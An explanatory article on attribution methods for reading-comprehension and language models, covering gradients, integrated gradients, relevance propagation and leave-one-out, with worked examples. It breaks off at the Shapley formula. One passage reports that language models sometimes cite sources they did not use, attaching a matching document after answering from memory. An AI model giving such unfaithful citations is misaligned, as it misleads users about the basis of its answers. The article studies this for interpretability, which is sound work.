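# Attribution methods for reading-comprehension models: how they work, what they highlight and how they are biased

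## Reading-comprehension models and attribution scores

A reading-comprehension model takes a passage of text and a question as input and answers the question from the passage. The answer may be a phrase copied from the passage, one of several listed options, or a sentence the model writes itself. These models are neural networks with millions or billions of parameters, and the answer alone doesn't show which input words led to it. Attribution methods try to identify those words by scoring each word or sentence of the input by its contribution to a particular answer. Software then usually shades the words by score, so that a developer can see whether a date came from the sentence that states it or from incidental wording elsewhere.

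### The task and its datasets

Much of the research uses the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Crowdworkers wrote its 107,785 questions on paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. A worker saw one paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted the shortest stretch of text that answered each. Every answer is therefore an answer span, a run of passage words with a start and an end position. For example, the answer span for "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity", from a clause about water vapor that "falls under gravity". Common noun phrases make up 31.8% of the answers and dates 8.9%.

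*RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) contains 27,933 passages and 97,687 questions from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. Each question has four options, and the answer need not appear in the passage. In one passage, a girl hands a letter back to the mailman and says she cannot pay the postage. She later explains that she had already learned the news from signs on the envelope. Pupils are asked why she handed the letter back. The correct option is that she already knew what was in it, and a wrong option repeats her excuse almost word for word.

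Crowdworkers judged that 59.2% of RACE questions need reasoning within or across sentences, against 20.5% for SQuAD in an earlier count that Lai and colleagues reproduce. In that earlier count, 39.8% of SQuAD questions needed only word matching, even though the workers who wrote them were told to use their own words and could not copy and paste. Rajpurkar and colleagues labeled 192 SQuAD examples by hand and found some difference in wording or syntax between question and passage in every one. The two counts don't strictly conflict, because they use different categories. Under either, a model could answer many SQuAD questions by looking for words that the question and passage share.

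*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) presents 112,779 questions, most of which require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. One asks for the earlier band of a musician in the rock band Mother Love Bone who died shortly before its album "Apple" came out. One paragraph identifies him as Andrew Wood, and another names Wood as the singer of Malfunkshun, the answer. Other questions compare two things, such as whether Iron Maiden and AC/DC come from the same country. In the "distractor" version, the model receives the two needed paragraphs shuffled with eight others that resemble the question. Crowdworkers marked the sentences that determine each answer.

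A large language model needs no special output for any of these formats. Its user puts the passages and the question into a prompt, and the model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, write the probability of the whole answer $Y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$, given context $C$ and question $X$, as a product over its tokens:

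$$p(Y \mid C, X) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid C, X, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Context attribution is the name for tracing such a written answer back to sentences or documents in the prompt.

### How a span model arrives at an answer

BERT, a network from Google, has an output layer simple enough to write down in full. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, join the question and the passage into one sequence with a separator between them. The network's layers let every position draw on every other position, to the left and to the right. The last layer puts out one vector $T_i$ for each word $i$, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT and 1,024 in the larger. (Strictly there is one vector per token, since BERT splits rare words into pieces.) To get answers out of these vectors the researchers added just two more, a start vector $S$ and an end vector $E$, and trained them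 on SQuAD together with the rest of the network. The probabilities that word $i$ starts or ends the answer are

$$P_{\text{start}}(i) = \frac{e^{S \cdot T_i}}{\sum_k e^{S \cdot T_k}}, \qquad P_{\text{end}}(i) = \frac{e^{E \cdot T_i}}{\sum_k e^{E \cdot T_k}}$$

The dot product $S \cdot T_i$ is the start score of word $i$, and the fraction turns the scores of all passage words into probabilities that add up to 1. A candidate span from $i$ to $j$ has the score $S \cdot T_i + E \cdot T_j$, and the model returns the highest-scoring span with $j \geq i$. Because exponentials turn sums into products, this is also the span with the largest $P_{\text{start}}(i) \times P_{\text{end}}(j)$. *Neural Arabic Question Answering* (2019) uses the product form and limits the end to at most fifteen words after the start.

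In a toy example with invented numbers, the passage is "The bridge opened in 1932. It cost six million pounds.", the question is "When did the bridge open?", and the model answers "1932" with probability 0.90. The start score is 5 for "1932", 2 for "six" and −3 for each of the other eight words. The start probability of "1932" is therefore $e^5 \approx 148.4$ divided by a total of about 156.2, which is 0.95. The end scores follow the same pattern, with "pounds" in place of "six", so the end probability is also 0.95, and the product of the two is 0.90. Most of the remaining probability goes to two wrong candidates, with about 0.045 each. One runs from "1932" to "pounds", and the other starts at "six" and ends at "1932", which the condition $j \geq i$ excludes.

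By the last layer, the vector for "1932" also contains information from the words around it and the whole question. Changing "When" can therefore change the start score of "1932", just as changing "opened" can.

The probabilities must add up to 1 over the passage words, so a model of this form has to divide all the probability among them even if the question is gibberish. Devlin and colleagues loosened this constraint for SQuAD 2.0, a later version of the dataset that includes unanswerable questions. They used a marker at the front of the sequence as an extra "no answer" position, and their model returns a span only if the span's score exceeds the marker's by a set threshold.

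For multiple-choice questions, a model can score each option instead of start and end positions. Devlin and colleagues tested BERT on a task with four possible continuations of a sentence by building one input sequence per option. The same learned vector turns each sequence into a score, and the four scores are converted into probabilities. If this method were applied to RACE, each sequence would contain the passage, the question and one option, and an attribution would explain the probability of an option.

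### Defining an attribution

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a definition that fits reading models with one addition. They treat the network as a function $F$ of $n$ input numbers, with $x$ as the actual input and $x'$ as a baseline input, an uninformative input for comparison. The attribution is a list of $n$ numbers in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the prediction. A span model has many possible outputs, one for each span, so the chosen output $y$ belongs in the notation too:

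$$A(F, x, y, x') = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$$

In the toy example, $x$ is the question plus the passage and $y$ is "1932". Words enter the network as vectors, and a word's score is normally the sum of the scores for each number in its vector.

Attributing an answer to a word requires a comparison with what would have happened without that word, and the baseline provides this comparison. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline for pictures and all-zero vectors for text. For a reading-comprehension model, one can also keep the passage and empty the question. The real input and the baseline then differ only in the question, so the scores measure what the question words add to the passage. With an all-zero baseline, the credit is divided among question and passage words.

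Attribution scores depend on which model output they explain. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) computed attributions for short answers to 120 questions with OLMoE-1B-7B, a language model, using integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from the baseline to the real input. It explained the same answer token in three ways: through its raw score before normalization, through its probability and through the logarithm of that probability. The resulting rankings of the prompt words agreed only moderately, with rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.62, where 1 would mean the same order. The raw score depends on the chosen token alone, while the probability and its logarithm also depend on how the input affects the other candidate tokens. An attribution "for 1932" is therefore ambiguous unless we know whether it explains the start score, the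 start probability or the product of 0.90.

With language models, one must also decide which words can receive a score, because each token the model writes becomes input for the next one. In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir", but "black" accounts for its meaning. When the model's own earlier words could receive scores, they took 29% of the total attribution in the 120 questions, and the question itself took 25%. A reader who wants to know how the prompt shaped the answer could easily misread these scores.

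*Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a software library for explaining language models, sorts attribution methods into two families. Perturbation methods change the input and record the effect on the output. The simplest, leave-one-out, removes one part of the input at a time. Gradient methods use the derivative of the output with respect to the input. A typical explanation requires 10 to 100 runs of the model or 5 to 20 gradient computations, which take seconds. The library can score tokens, words or sentences, and defaults to whole words because word fragments are hard to interpret. All of these methods are local, as defined in the survey *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Luo, Ivison and colleagues, 2021), because they explain a single prediction rather than the model's general logic.

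### Why reading differs from sentiment classification

Poché and colleagues demonstrate their library on an emotion classifier, which labels the sentence "We are thrilled to present you Interpreto!" as joy. The highest score goes to "thrilled", which is easy to accept because the word suggests joy in almost any sentence.

Hardly any word in a reading passage has a fixed role like that. In the bridge passage, "opened" helps to pick out "1932" only because the question contains "open". If the question becomes "How much did the bridge cost?", "opened" is no longer relevant and "cost" leads to "six million pounds", although the passage is the same. For this reason, Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, argue that scores for single words suit reading comprehension less well than sentiment analysis. They favor pairwise attribution,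 which scores the connection between two words.

A list of single-word scores cannot show that one word matters because of another, so a method has to divide the credit between them, and there is no obvious way to do this. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, give a simple example in which the output is the smaller of two inputs. This is a crude stand-in for an answer that needs both a cue in the question and a match in the passage. If the inputs go from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3, the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients assigns the whole rise to the input that ended at 1, while the Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over every order in which the inputs could change, assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two "somewhat subjective".

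Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, trace the difficulty to an assumption behind heat maps in general, that the parts of an input contribute independently. They report this assumption without endorsing it, and for reading comprehension it is false almost by definition.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose a heat map for the toy question highlights "When", "opened" and "1932". Most people would find it convincing because it is plausible, meaning that it agrees with the reasons a person would give. Faithfulness, however, is the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that many papers treat plausibility and faithfulness as the same thing.

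A SQuAD question shows them coming apart. The passage reports that the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility before the Super Bowl and that the Broncos practiced at Stanford University. The question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" A person needs the word "Broncos", since without it there is no telling which team is meant. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, found that for their model "Broncos" was the least important word in the question by its gradient. When they deleted it, the model still answered "Stanford University". Its start probability went from 0.90 to 0.92 and its end probability from 0.89 to 0.88. A heat map with "Broncos" in bright red would have been plausible and wrong about this model. The map that left the word blank looked broken, but it was the faithful one, and the fault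 lay with the model. (The shortened question is not proper English, so the test has its own weaknesses, but a model that depended on the team's name should have lost some confidence.)

This is why human approval can't serve as a test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They extend the warning to human-made labels, which reflect what a model *should* do. The sentences that crowdworkers marked in HotpotQA are such labels, so an attribution that picks out exactly those sentences has been shown to be plausible, not faithful. Better user performance with explanations doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would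 soon learn to trust the nicer-looking maps and would make better decisions, even though every map was unfaithful.

The same gap appears in language models' citations. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document that supports the answer. The model may have used the document, or it may have answered from its training and attached a matching source afterwards; the output is the same either way. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

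A model's prior knowledge also complicates scores based on deletion. Trinh and colleagues point out that a passage that supports the answer can score near zero if the model would have given the same answer without it. They count this as a failure of the methods. That seems right if the aim is to find the evidence for an answer, but the low score is correct if the aim is to learn whether the passage affected the model's answer.

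Researchers can't observe a model's decision process directly, so they measure faithfulness through proxies. Two common ones are sufficiency, the drop in confidence when only the highlighted words remain, and comprehensiveness, the drop when those words are removed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions, that their results can vary across tasks and models, and that faithfulness remains an "open validation problem". Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be faithful everywhere, so they prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or input. They give the example of a method that works for the sentiment of movie reviews but fails for question answering.

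## Methods that use gradients

Gradient methods score a word by how the model's output responds to changes in the word's vector. Software for neural networks already computes such derivatives during training, in a step called the backward pass, and a single pass yields scores for every word of the question and passage. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) timed one example on a single graphics card and found the backward pass fast, at 0.027 seconds compared with 0.069 for the language model's ordinary run.

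### The plain gradient and gradient times input

Write $x_t$ for the vector of word $t$ and $F$ for the output to explain, such as the start probability of "1932" in the bridge passage. The gradient $\nabla_{x_t}F$ contains one derivative for each number in the vector. Shading a word takes a single number, and the plain-gradient method uses the gradient's length:

$$a_t = \lVert \nabla_{x_t} F \rVert$$

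Liu and colleagues prove that when the score is computed with ordinary Euclidean length, it is, to a first approximation, the largest change in $F$ per unit of distance that a tiny shift of the word's vector can cause.

A gradient measures sensitivity to tiny changes in an input, but an input can contribute to the output even where its gradient is 0. Sundararajan and colleagues give a counterexample with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, although the input caused the entire rise. Gradients also shrink as a reading model's probability for an answer approaches 1, even though the evidence for the answer has not become weaker. The derivative of a softmax probability $p$ with respect to its own score is $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.05 for "1932", with a start probability of 0.95, compared with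 0.25 for a probability of 0.5.

Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the word's vector, component by component, and adds up the products:

$$a_t = \nabla_{x_t} F \cdot x_t$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input is an idea from linear models, where the output is a sum of coefficients times values and each product is exactly what that input contributed. For a neural network, the score estimates how much the output would fall if the word's vector shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stayed constant. In deep networks the gradient often changes abruptly, which makes the scores noisy. SmoothGrad, a common remedy, averages the gradient over many copies of the input, each with random noise added.

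### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at one point with the average slope along a path. The path is the straight line from the baseline input $x'$ to the real input $x$, and $\alpha$ gives the fraction of the way travelled. The score of input number $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

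Averaging the slope along the path solves the problem in the counterexample above. From a baseline of 0 to the input of 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full rise of the function.

Software approximates the integral by a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

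Each point requires one gradient computation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to come within 5% of the integral, though their translation model needed 100 to 1,000. *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA* (Ramnath, Nema and colleagues, 2020) used 50.

### A match between two words, worked in full

Let $q$ be 1 if a question word such as "open" is present and 0 if it is missing. Let $p$ be the same for the passage word "opened", and let $F(q,p) = q \cdot p$ be the match between them. Both words are present, so $F = 1$. If either were missing, $F$ would be 0. The derivative of $F$ with respect to $q$ is $p$, and with respect to $p$ it is $q$.

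Gradient times input gives each word a score of $1 \times 1 = 1$. The two scores add up to 2, although the output is 1, because the method credits each word with the whole match.

For integrated gradients, first suppose that the baseline sets both words to zero, $(q', p') = (0, 0)$. At fraction $\alpha$ of the path, both $q$ and $p$ equal $\alpha$. The derivative for $q$ is therefore $\alpha$, which averages 0.5 over the path, and the distance $q - q'$ is 1. The question word gets $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, and the passage word gets 0.5 by the same calculation.

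If we empty only the question, the baseline is $(0, 1)$. Along the path, $q$ equals $\alpha$ and $p$ stays at 1. The derivative for $q$ is 1 throughout, so the question word gets $1 \times 1 = 1$. The derivative for $p$ still averages 0.5, but $p$ doesn't change, so the passage word gets $0.5 \times 0 = 0$.

| Emptied in the baseline | Question word | Passage word | Sum | Change in $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
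| Both | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Question only | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Passage only | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

All three results pass the check that the scores sum to the change in $F$. The function and the input are the same each time, yet "opened" scores 0, 0.5 or 1. It scores 0 when it is present both before and after the change under study, so the zero doesn't mean that the model ignored it.

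The finite sum leaves a small error. With both words emptied and 50 points, each score comes out at 0.51 instead of 0.5, so the total is 2% too high. With 20 points, the total is 5% too high. The trapezoidal rule, which gives the two end points half weight, is exact here. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses this rule with 64 steps to trace what raised a single attention weight inside a model.

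### The properties claimed for the method

Sundararajan and colleagues justify integrated gradients by axioms rather than experiments. Their reason is that every empirical test they could think of mixed up three sources of error: the altered inputs, a badly behaved model and a badly behaved attribution method. The main properties are these:

- Completeness: the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, as in the table.
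- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. A second part requires a score of zero for any variable on which the function doesn't depend.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, whatever their internal wiring. Training can end at different weights that compute one function, and the explanation shouldn't depend on which weights it happened to reach.
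- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two outputs are the weighted sum of their scores.
- Symmetry: two variables that are interchangeable in the function, with equal values in both the input and the baseline, get equal scores.

Any path that moves each input steadily from its baseline to its actual value would give the first four, but not necessarily symmetry. In the product example, a path could first raise $q$ to 1 and then raise $p$. While $q$ rises, $p$ is 0 and $F$ doesn't change, so $p$ would get all the credit just because it moved second. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats symmetric variables alike. (Averages over several paths can do so too, as in the Shapley–Shubik method.) If the user empties only the question, symmetry doesn't guarantee the two words equal credit, because they then have different baselines.

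The sensitivity axiom covers only the case where a single feature differs from the baseline. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) informally paraphrases it more broadly, as a guarantee that influential variables always get some attribution. The product example contradicts this paraphrase: with only the question emptied, the passage word influences $F$ but scores 0. More generally, the axioms guarantee consistent accounting between two inputs, but not that the baseline is sensible or that the model behaves normally along the path.

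### Choosing the output to explain

Ramnath and colleagues write the output of their span model as the joint probability of the answer's start and end words. Explaining the start word alone would leave out whatever made the model end an answer like "six million pounds" at "pounds" rather than "six".

A span's raw score is the sum of a start score and an end score, so by linearity its attribution is the sum of the attributions for those two scores, and the user can inspect each separately. The same holds for the logarithm of the joint probability, but not for the joint probability itself, which is a product.

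Another option is to attribute the difference between two candidates' scores. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) does this to explain why a model prefers a singular verb to a plural one. For the bridge passage, the same approach would explain why the model chose "1932" over "six million pounds". A word that raises both scores equally would get no attribution.

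### Choosing what to empty

Mudrakarta and colleagues empty the question and keep the image, table or passage to study how models use question words. For their image model, they leave out cases where the empty question produces the same top answer as the full question, because they consider the scores uninformative in those cases. This is reasonable for a single heat map, but any average over the remaining examples omits the cases in which the model needed the question least.

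Emptying both the question and the passage suits a developer who also wants to see which passage words the model used. Emptying only the passage keeps the question fixed, which is the reverse of what Mudrakarta and colleagues did.

One must also choose an "empty" vector as the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives an output near zero. They defend the all-zero vector for text because training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects that a padding vector is untrained and could lie close to a real word by accident. He prefers the "mask" token, which stood in for arbitrary words during BERT's training. Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, see no consensus on the best baseline. They construct one for each input by moving the input step by step towards an example from another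 class, so the attribution compares the input with a specific alternative.

### Sum or norm

Integrated gradients produces a score for each component of a word's vector, so each word has hundreds of scores. Adding a word's scores keeps the sign and preserves completeness. Ramnath and colleagues instead take the Euclidean norm of each word's scores and rescale the results into a probability distribution over the passage. A norm is never negative, so a word that counted against the answer can look as important as one that counted for it.

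The bridge passage, with its start scores of 5 for "1932", 2 for "six" and −3 for the other words, shows how much this can matter. Take the start probability of "1932" as the output and a baseline in which all ten scores are 0, so that every word has a probability of 0.10. Integrated gradients from that baseline to the real scores gives

- +0.77 to "1932",
- −0.15 to "six",
- +0.03 to each of the other eight words.

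The total is 0.85, which matches the rise from 0.10 to 0.95. "Six" gets a negative score because it is another candidate answer and takes probability away from the correct one. Without the minus sign, it becomes the second most important word in the passage. Ramnath and colleagues report that the later layers of BERT emphasize other numbers in "how many" questions. With norms, we can't tell whether those numbers raised or lowered the answer's probability.

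### Attributions at an inner layer

Layer-wise integrated gradients generalizes that last calculation, which started from the start scores rather than the words. Ramnath and colleagues treat everything below layer $l$ of BERT as a black box that supplies vectors to the layer, and write $f_l$ for the rest of the network, from layer $l$ to the answer. They run integrated gradients on $f_l$, from zero vectors to the vectors that layer $l$ received. Repeating this for all twelve layers gives twelve heat maps of the same passage.

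The maps have word labels, but above the first layer a vector no longer stands for one word, because each layer mixes information between positions. Suppose the first layer multiplies $q$ by $p$ and stores the result at the position of "opened". An attribution at the second layer then gives that position the full score of 1 and the question word 0, even if the baseline empties everything. The score of 1 means that the *position* of "opened" carried the information by then, and part of that information came from the question.

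The raw start score of "1932" depends only on that position's final vector, so attributing this score to the last layer's output vectors puts all the attribution on the answer, for any passage and any model with this architecture. The highlighting should therefore drift somewhat towards the answer in later layers, whatever BERT has learned.

The method's guarantee of implementation invariance now covers only the part of the network above layer $l$, since two networks can compute the same function with different inner vectors. The argument for the zero baseline also concerned only word vectors at the input, and no comparable argument shows that a zero vector halfway up BERT means "no information".

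The paper's displayed formula leaves out the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, which its algorithm includes, so readers who want to reproduce the BERT experiment should follow the algorithm. Without this factor, the calculation gives an average gradient and completeness fails. In the product example with only the question emptied, the scores would be 1 and 0.5, which sum to 1.5.

*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends layer-wise attribution to diffusion language models, which write text by filling in masked positions over several rounds. It uses a masked prompt as its baseline and sums the components of each vector, so the scores add up to the effect of inserting the prompt, and a negative score marks a token that suppresses the target.

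### Vectors that match no word

A straight path from an empty baseline vector to the vector for "opened" passes through points that don't correspond to any word. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, argue that a network trained on real word vectors may have meaningless gradients at such points. Their algorithm instead follows a path that stays close to real words. At each step, it picks a real word near the current one and adjusts the new word's vector just enough to keep every component moving steadily towards the baseline.

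Sanyal and Ren tested this method on three BERT-type models and three sets of film reviews, and it beat ordinary integrated gradients in eight of the nine combinations. The path points also moved closer to real words. For DistilBERT on one dataset, the average distance to the nearest word fell from 0.34 to 0.23. But there is only weak evidence that this explains the improvement, because the correlation between this distance and attribution quality averaged just 0.32 and ranged from −0.68 to 1.00.

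Enguehard repeated the comparison with the mask token as the baseline, and ordinary integrated gradients now had higher comprehensiveness than the bent path in all nine combinations. For DistilBERT on the same dataset, Sanyal and Ren had measured 0.25 for the straight path and 0.31 for the bent one, while Enguehard measured 0.45 and 0.38. Much of the original problem seems to have come from the padding baseline rather than the straight path. All these tests concern sentiment, so the results may not carry over to reading comprehension.

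Enguehard's own method, sequential integrated gradients, addresses a different problem. If all words move at once, the sentence halfway along may mean something else entirely. The method therefore moves one word at a time from the mask to its real vector and keeps the others fixed. In the product example, each word gets a score of 1, so the scores no longer sum to the overall change. Instead, the scores for each word's components sum to the output for the full sentence minus the output with that word masked.

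Sequential integrated gradients is therefore the same as leave-one-out with a mask, apart from a rescaling that divides every word's score by the same number. Leave-one-out needs only one extra run of the model per word instead of dozens of gradients. Enguehard's calculations with BERT took about five days for 2,000 IMDB reviews. Sequential integrated gradients scored best in most of his tests, but this is not very surprising because those tests also mask words and measure the effect.

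*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) also uses real words, but it first places evenly spaced points on the straight line and then replaces each with a nearby word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead uses a diffusion model trained to predict masked tokens at every position, so the mask vector has a learned meaning of "no information here". The paper describes the entire path as similar to the model's training inputs. This is convincing for the two ends, but a point halfway between the mask and "opened" is still not a token from the vocabulary.

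The objection is strongest for ordinary language models, which write from left to right, because they have no trained mask. Liu and colleagues gave LLaMA-3.2 one prompt and examined the gradients along a path starting from all-zero vectors. Near this baseline, the gradients were large and fell almost entirely on the first few tokens, whatever those tokens were. The researchers attribute this to the "attention sink", a tendency of such models to direct attention to the start of the text. These large gradients dominated the average and made it hard to pick out "Columbia", the word that mattered most for the prediction. The method also required about 20 times as much computation as a plain gradient.

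They then compared methods on LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word depends on clues in earlier sentences, and on German–English translation. The test zeroes out the highest-scoring tokens and records the fall in the correct token's log-probability, so more negative is better. These are results for three of their twelve combinations of model and dataset:

| Method | LLaMA-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | Gemma-3 4B, translation |
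|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.23 | −0.29 | −0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.69 | −1.39 | −1.34 |
| Gradient times input | −1.12 | −1.39 | −1.17 |
| Best method of Liu and colleagues | −1.17 | −1.55 | −1.20 |

The paper's three new methods are gradient norms, like the plain gradient, but two of them explain the whole distribution over next tokens or the model's confidence instead of one token's score. The new methods significantly beat the best older method in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. Integrated gradients did best in one, translation with Gemma-3 4B.

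The evidence on integrated gradients is mixed. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to choose the tokens for steering a model's behavior, found integrated gradients more reliable than plain gradients or SmoothGrad on both text-only and image-and-text models. The two papers differ in models, tasks and tests, so their results don't refute each other. The safest conclusion is that integrated gradients can fail badly on some language models, so users should test the method on their own model before trusting its attributions.

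### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network, layer by layer, to the input. It needs no path and, in its usual form for language models, no baseline. At each neuron, a rule divides the neuron's share of the score, called its relevance, among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a neuron's value of 4 came from contributions of 3 and 1, the two inputs receive three quarters and one quarter of its relevance. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what constant terms in the network absorb. This conservation property corresponds to completeness, except that the scores add up to the output itself rather than to its change from a baseline.

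LRP needs a separate rule for products, which are common in transformers (the type of network behind BERT and today's language models) because attention multiplies weights by vectors. Earlier versions of LRP treat the attention weight as a constant and pass all the relevance to the vector. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) splits the relevance equally between the two. For $q \cdot p$, with $q$ in the role of the attention weight, the earlier rule gives 0 to $q$ and 1 to $p$, while AttnLRP gives 0.5 to each. Integrated gradients produced the same two answers with different baselines, so choosing a rule in LRP amounts to the same choice as choosing a baseline there.

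*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) shows that the equal split also breaks implementation invariance. For example, if a network computes $(q \cdot p) \cdot r$, the first split gives half to $r$ and the second gives a quarter each to $q$ and $p$. If it computes $q \cdot (p \cdot r)$ instead, $q$ gets half, so the explanation depends on the order of multiplication even though the function is the same.

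AttnLRP still does well on some models in practice. Arras and colleagues tested it on about 29,000 sentences in which a model had to choose a singular or plural verb, and checked whether the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. They kept only correct predictions.

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Plain gradient | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
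| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| LRP, attention weights constant | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 |

The plain gradient did as well as AttnLRP on BERT but was barely better than chance on Llama. Arras and colleagues can't explain why the model families differ so much. They left out integrated gradients because a user without ground truth has no way to choose its baseline. Their own ground truth is also limited, because the subject is the word a model *should* use and a high score therefore partly reflects plausibility.

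AttnLRP takes little more computation than one backward pass. Arras and colleagues showed that it can run as a modified gradient times input. The software leaves each product's value unchanged but halves the gradient that passes back through it. On BERT, this version was nearly twice as fast as the original code.

### What is in use in 2026

Researchers are still revising relevance propagation for transformers. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier versions violated conservation because they ignored the positional encoding, which marks each word's position in the input. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches the rules to the basic operations that the software records during a run, so that each model does not need new code. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), which studies models of gene activity, uses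 a masking test to choose the rules for each architecture. The test selected AttnLRP for a model based on the language model Pythia but not for one based on Gemma 2.

General-purpose tools mostly offer the older gradient methods. Poché and colleagues include six in their library, among them the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, but not relevance propagation, which is mainly available in specialized packages. By default, the library computes attributions for raw scores rather than probabilities. It also multiplies gradients by the input, so selecting the plain gradient gives gradient times input unless the user turns the multiplication off. Its attribution module supports text classifiers and models that generate text. A BERT model with separate start and end outputs is neither, so its user has to choose the output, baseline and sign by hand.

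## Methods that remove or replace parts of the input

Perturbation methods don't need gradients, so they work even when the user has no access to the model's internals, as long as the model outputs probabilities. They differ in which parts of the input they remove, in what combinations, and in how they turn the changes in the answer's probability into scores. Each new combination requires another run of the model.

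### Leave-one-out

Let $N$ be the set of input parts that receive scores, and let $v(R)$ be the probability of the original answer when only the parts in $R$ remain. The leave-one-out score of part $i$ is

$$a_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

A part can be a word, a sentence or a whole document. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses the logarithm of the probability and counts $n+1$ runs for $n$ parts, one with the full input and one for each part removed. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 42 sentences in a HotpotQA context, so removing each sentence in turn would take 43 runs.

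In the product example, $F = q \cdot p$, removing either word lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each word scores 1 and the scores add up to 2, as with gradient times input.

Now suppose that either of two words is enough. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 if the words are present and 0 if they are missing, with

$$F = 1 - (1-a)(1-b)$$

With both words present, $F = 1$. Without $a$, the output is still $1 - 1 \times 0 = 1$, so $a$ scores 0, and so does $b$. Yet removing both words lowers the output to 0, so it depends entirely on them.

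The same thing happens when a passage states a fact twice. If the bridge passage says "The bridge opened in 1932" and later mentions "its opening in 1932", the model can still find the answer when either sentence is removed. Leave-one-out then gives both sentences a score near zero, and a developer could wrongly conclude that the model got the date from somewhere else. The plain gradient has the same problem, since the derivative of $F$ with respect to $a$ is $1-b$, which is 0 when $b$ is present.

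The opposite test keeps one part and removes all the others. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou et al., 2025) calls this single text contribution. It finds both copies of a repeated fact but fails when the answer needs two facts together. If one sentence says that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie, neither alone supports the answer that Alice is taller than Charlie.

### Shapley values

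Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among cooperating players. To compute them for text, we start with no parts, add the parts one at a time and record how much each one raises the answer's probability. A part's score is its average gain over all possible orders. As a formula over subsets, with $n$ parts, this is

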